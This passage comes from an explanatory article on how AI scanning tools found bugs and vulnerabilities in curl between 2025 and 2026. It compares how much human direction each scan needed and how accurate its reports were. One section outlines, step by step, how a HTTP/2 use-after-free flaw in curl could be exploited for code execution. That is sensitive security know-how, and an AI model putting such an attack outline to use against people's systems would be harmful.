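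Stenberg said in a LinkedIn post that good reports had replaced slop. Elektroniktidningen also found that maintainers of glibc (a basic library for Linux programs), the text editor Vim and the JavaScript system Node.js agreed with him under the post. Their agreement is only partly independent of the poll, which also included glibc.

One reading is that Rogers's reports started the change. They reached curl months before the general improvement, and Stenberg's praise of them was widely read. By 3 October 2025 another person had offered Stenberg between 10 and 100 findings from similar work. Because of the lists, curl also got access to ZeroPath and began working regularly with Rogers and with Fort at Aisle. The trials of AI reviewers followed soon afterward.

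The other reading is that maintainers changed their minds when the reports they received improved. The dates favor this, because slop was still arriving after Rogers's lists, and curl closed its bounty about four months after them. In *The pressure*, Stenberg recalled the slop, then the end of the bounty, then high-quality reports, which he dated to about March 2026. He did not mention Rogers. In the poll and the LinkedIn thread, other maintainers described the reports their own projects received.

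Rogers's lists probably influenced how curl used AI tools, but there is little sign that they changed opinion elsewhere. Better tools would explain why so many projects saw the same improvement at about the same time.

Some people still object to AI on principle. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that many of them told him to ignore AI-assisted reports and not to let large AI companies control the project. He did not say how many were maintainers.

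Stenberg accepted that people could reasonably object to the technology, but he thought that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users. Some curl developers also sell support, so they have a contractual duty to provide secure releases. Curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months, and Stenberg believed that AI had played some part in every one, so a rule against AI would have left almost none to read.

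## How much human direction AI scans of curl needed, August 2025 to November 2026

Finding and fixing a bug takes several steps: choosing a program to search, steering the search, checking the candidate issues, judging how serious they are, writing a fix and accepting it. A search is human-directed if a person makes the decisions at each step, and autonomous if the system does. No scan of curl's real code was fully autonomous, because the maintainers always made the final decision on how serious a bug was and which fixes to accept.

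The other steps varied more. The table covers a US government contest, Rogers's lists, and work with tools from the companies Aisle and Anthropic.

| Scan | Chose the target | Steered the search | Checked candidates | Wrote fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Organizers | AI systems | AI systems | AI systems |
| Rogers's lists, from September 2025 | Rogers | Rogers and ZeroPath | Rogers at first, then mostly maintainers | Mostly maintainers |
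| Aisle, from September 2025 | Aisle, later also Stenberg | Aisle's staff and tools, shares unknown | Aisle to an unknown extent, then maintainers | Maintainers and Aisle |
| Mythos, May 2026 | Stenberg | An unnamed person and Mythos, shares unknown | Mythos, perhaps with that person, then maintainers | Maintainers |
| CVE-2026-92392, September 2026 | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown, then maintainers | Curl project |
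| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | A curl maintainer | Apparently OSS-Scanner alone | Apparently OSS-Scanner alone, then maintainers | Mostly maintainers |

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. Curl was one of the programs in the final, held at the security conference DEF CON in August 2025.

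According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on repairing vulnerabilities with AI agents, the organizers assigned programs to the systems during the contest, and the rules barred teams from touching their systems after deploying them, even to repair a breakdown. The systems had to find bugs and write patches within fixed budgets for computing and LLM use. The organizers checked the patches by hand afterward.

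The organizers had planted the flaws in curl. Stenberg looked through the five curl tasks and found six planted flaws in four of them. The fifth task listed none, and he could not tell whether that was a trick. Three of the six were almost the same error, an invalid memory address in the code for a made-up protocol. One of these protocols was called "totallyfineprotocl." Another flaw copied part of a server's response into a 64-byte space without checking its length. A subtler one used a list with 60 entries, one for each second of a minute, so curl would read past the end of the list during a leap second.

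Stenberg judged the flaws straightforward and suspected that many tools could now find them. He thought the systems' main difficulty was probably the number of other issues they reported, some real and some not, since ZeroPath alone had listed hundreds in curl. He had seen little about what the systems found. The contest scored finding and patching, so it was a poor test of whether an AI system can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

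Rogers's lists fall near the middle of the scale because he chose the target and steered the tool but forwarded most of the candidate issues without checking them.

### Aisle's 35 vulnerabilities

Aisle's work on curl began to produce results while the maintainers were still reading Rogers's first list. On 23 September 2025, Fort reported a vulnerability that they were able to confirm. A year later, *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) put the company's total at 35 CVEs, more than any other group or individual had found in curl.

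Stenberg credited Aisle's findings to both people and software. Several of the company's engineers had spent a lot of time running their AI tools on curl, and Aisle employees had written several dozen changes to curl's code. He praised the findings as detailed and accurate, "backed up by a team of skilled humans."

Aisle (2026) reported that its staff steered its AI system at least once, though the company calls the system autonomous. The system had flagged a problem in the part of curl that uses wolfSSH, a library for secure logins and file transfers. Staff noticed this and directed the system at that code, where it found two more vulnerabilities.

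The company's figures divide the 35 into four batches:

- **Before the bounty ended:** five CVEs, along with 24 other changes to curl.
- **June 2026:** six CVEs. Aisle (2026) wrote that Joshua Rogers, by then a member of its research team, had reported them all. One of the flaws had been in curl since March 2001.
- **Early September 2026:** six CVEs, all of which Fort reported.
- **October 2026:** 18 CVEs, from an audit that Aisle says Stenberg requested.

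Aisle also counts 160 other bugs. The public records barely distinguish people's work from that of tools. Curl credits Rogers with finding one flaw and Fort with finding another, and credits Stenberg with fixing both. These credits identify who reported each flaw, but Rogers or Fort could have received one whether they had spent a week on the flaw or only read the tool's output.

### The Mythos scan

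In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public yet. The company offered access to some open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access but still didn't have it weeks later. He agreed instead to let someone who already had access, whom he did not name, scan curl for him.

The report arrived on 6 May, covering 178,000 lines of code and listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities." After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one as a LOW-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described limitations that curl's documentation already covered. The report also listed about twenty bugs that Mythos had not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

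The unnamed person's share of the work is unclear. According to a note in the report, the scan was a "hand-driven analysis using LLM subagents for parallel file reads" (additional AI agents read many files at once), and the main session checked every finding against the source code. "Hand-driven" may mean that the person directed the search closely, or only that the scan did not use conventional analyzers. The model itself may also have done the checking. Stenberg was amused that an AI had called its own findings confirmed.

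He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. He wrote that the model might be slightly better than earlier tools, but that he saw no evidence of a large difference.

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could not find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Aisle then scanned the code and sent 29 reports. The maintainers accepted six as LOW-severity vulnerabilities, and Aisle says that only one of the 29 was a false positive. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) presented this as a six-to-zero win for his company's system.

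Fort pointed out two strengths of the comparison. Stenberg had published the empty results before Aisle ran its scan, and curl's maintainers judged what Aisle found. The comparison is weaker evidence about autonomy, because Fort did not say how much time his colleagues spent steering the tool or checking its reports before sending them. The other two tools' earlier findings had also been fixed, so an empty list did not mean they had never found anything.

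### The HIGH-severity flaw

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious curl vulnerability in almost three years. Stenberg wrote in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that Tong had found it with OSS-Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Curl had not yet signed up for the service, so Anthropic apparently chose the target.

Stenberg only presumed that the company's AI models had been involved. He is very likely right, since Anthropic (2026) says it uses Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In its wider program, outside security firms help check the findings, and people review them before they go to maintainers. But it is not known whether Tong's report went through the same process, or how much of the search and demonstration was Tong's own work.

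The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. By then, the memory may contain something else. Stenberg's post and The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) describe an attack in roughly these steps:

1. A program uses curl to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The connection uses HTTP/2, which can carry several transfers at once.
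2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. Curl marks the transfer as finished, then sends the rest of the file anyway. If the leftover data looks like a new request, curl treats it as one and links it to its record of the old transfer.
4. The program deletes that record. Curl later receives data from the server and puts it in the same memory.
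5. Curl follows the old link, mistakes the server's data for its own record, and can end up running code that the attacker supplied.

Tong's report included a working demonstration of this. A real attacker would need to know how the victim's copy of curl was built and how it arranged its memory, and would have only about 23 bytes for the code. The most likely result was a crash, so the maintainers rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL. They had confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that curl had published only two other HIGH-severity CVEs since 2021. The other 23 CVEs in the October release were all rated LOW, according to The Hacker News.

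An AI scan that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the code has none. This flaw had been in every release since February 2025, so it was there when Rogers, Aisle and the person with Mythos ran their scans, and none of them is known to have reported it. The Mythos report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and said the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, the category that includes use-after-free errors.

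### OSS-Scanner's 45 reports

At the end of October, the curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for OSS-Scanner. Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines, and Stenberg did not think the company had officially said which model it used or how often it would repeat the scans. On 5 November the maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities in curl, one of MEDIUM severity and 44 LOW. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not analyzed when Stenberg wrote about the scan on 18 November.

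Of the scans of curl's real code, this one came closest to being autonomous. Each finding came with a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a proposed fix. Stenberg did not mention anyone at Anthropic steering the search or reviewing the results, though someone may have done so.

After the email, people did most of the work. Stenberg filed the 45 reports on GitHub one by one, spreading them over several days to spare his colleagues. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of LOW severity, including the one OSS-Scanner had rated MEDIUM. Another 36 reports were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

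Stenberg wrote that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has run into, and that many of these were unlikely to matter in practice. Eleven of the 41 real defects still needed fixing on 18 November. Stenberg welcomed the scan because it improved curl, but thought the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial.

### Comparing the rates

| Scan | Reports counted | Real defects | Vulnerabilities |
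|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers's first list | Over 200 candidate issues | About 50 fixed (25%) | *no count* |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
| Aisle, August 2026 | 29 reports | 28 (97%) | 6 (21%) |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Rogers's list was a tool's mostly unreviewed output, while the Mythos and OSS-Scanner rows include only what each tool had classed as a vulnerability. If the roughly twenty other bugs in the Mythos report were nearly all real, counting them would raise Mythos's share of real defects from 40% to almost 90%. The figure for Rogers also leaves out real defects that were too minor to fix. Aisle's counts of real defects and false positives come from the company itself.

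Anthropic's wider program has the same difficulty. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before any triage. But the program calculates its "true positive rate" only from findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts as true positives both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. A rate based on all candidates could be much lower.

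The scans also searched different versions of curl's code. Before the Mythos scan, ZeroPath, Aisle's tools and Codex Security had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over eight to ten months. Stenberg pointed out that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones. A later tool could therefore find fewer bugs even if it were better.

The maintainers' stricter standard for LOW also makes OSS-Scanner's 11% look worse than it would have a year earlier. It does not affect the 91%, because a report downgraded to an ordinary bug still describes a real defect. Stenberg considered the reports high-quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities."

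### What the tools still did badly

Severity is hard to judge from the code alone, because it depends on how other programs use curl. Some AI-written reports describe a failure that would happen every time a program used curl in a certain way, so the program's developers would notice it at once. Stenberg wrote that researchers almost never rate a problem too low. He did not blame only AI for this, since human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

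Stenberg also found OSS-Scanner's reports too long, even for simple bugs, and thought people still wrote much better ones. He suggested that a person write a short paragraph explaining the problem and put the full AI-written report after it.

In May Stenberg wrote that AI tools could often propose a patch, but that the patch usually did not fully solve the problem. A few of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. In June Aisle reported that its platform had generated the fixes for three of its six CVEs, but did not say whether its engineers had edited them.

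### Rogers's skill and the tool's part

Rogers's experience clearly helped. His own rule produced many of his critical findings, and someone who had tried only one of the weaker scanners might have concluded that the technology did not work. Aisle's results also suggest that experience helped, because experienced researchers ran its tools and Stenberg praised both the researchers and the software.

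But his skill in checking results cannot explain most of the fixes, because he had not checked most of the candidates. For the first list, the tool arguably did most of the work of finding bugs, and people who knew curl very well mainly sorted the results.

It is harder to say how much Rogers's rule and repeated scans added, because nobody has published a comparison of ZeroPath runs on the same version of curl with and without them.

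By 2026, finding bugs with AI took less expertise. Stenberg wrote in May that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could find security problems with modern AI models, and OSS-Scanner later found dozens of real defects with no known expert guidance. The models had improved since Rogers's scans, so this does not prove that he was unnecessary in 2025. The maintainers' knowledge remained essential, as it took them days to work out that only five of the 45 vulnerabilities OSS-Scanner reported were actually vulnerabilities.
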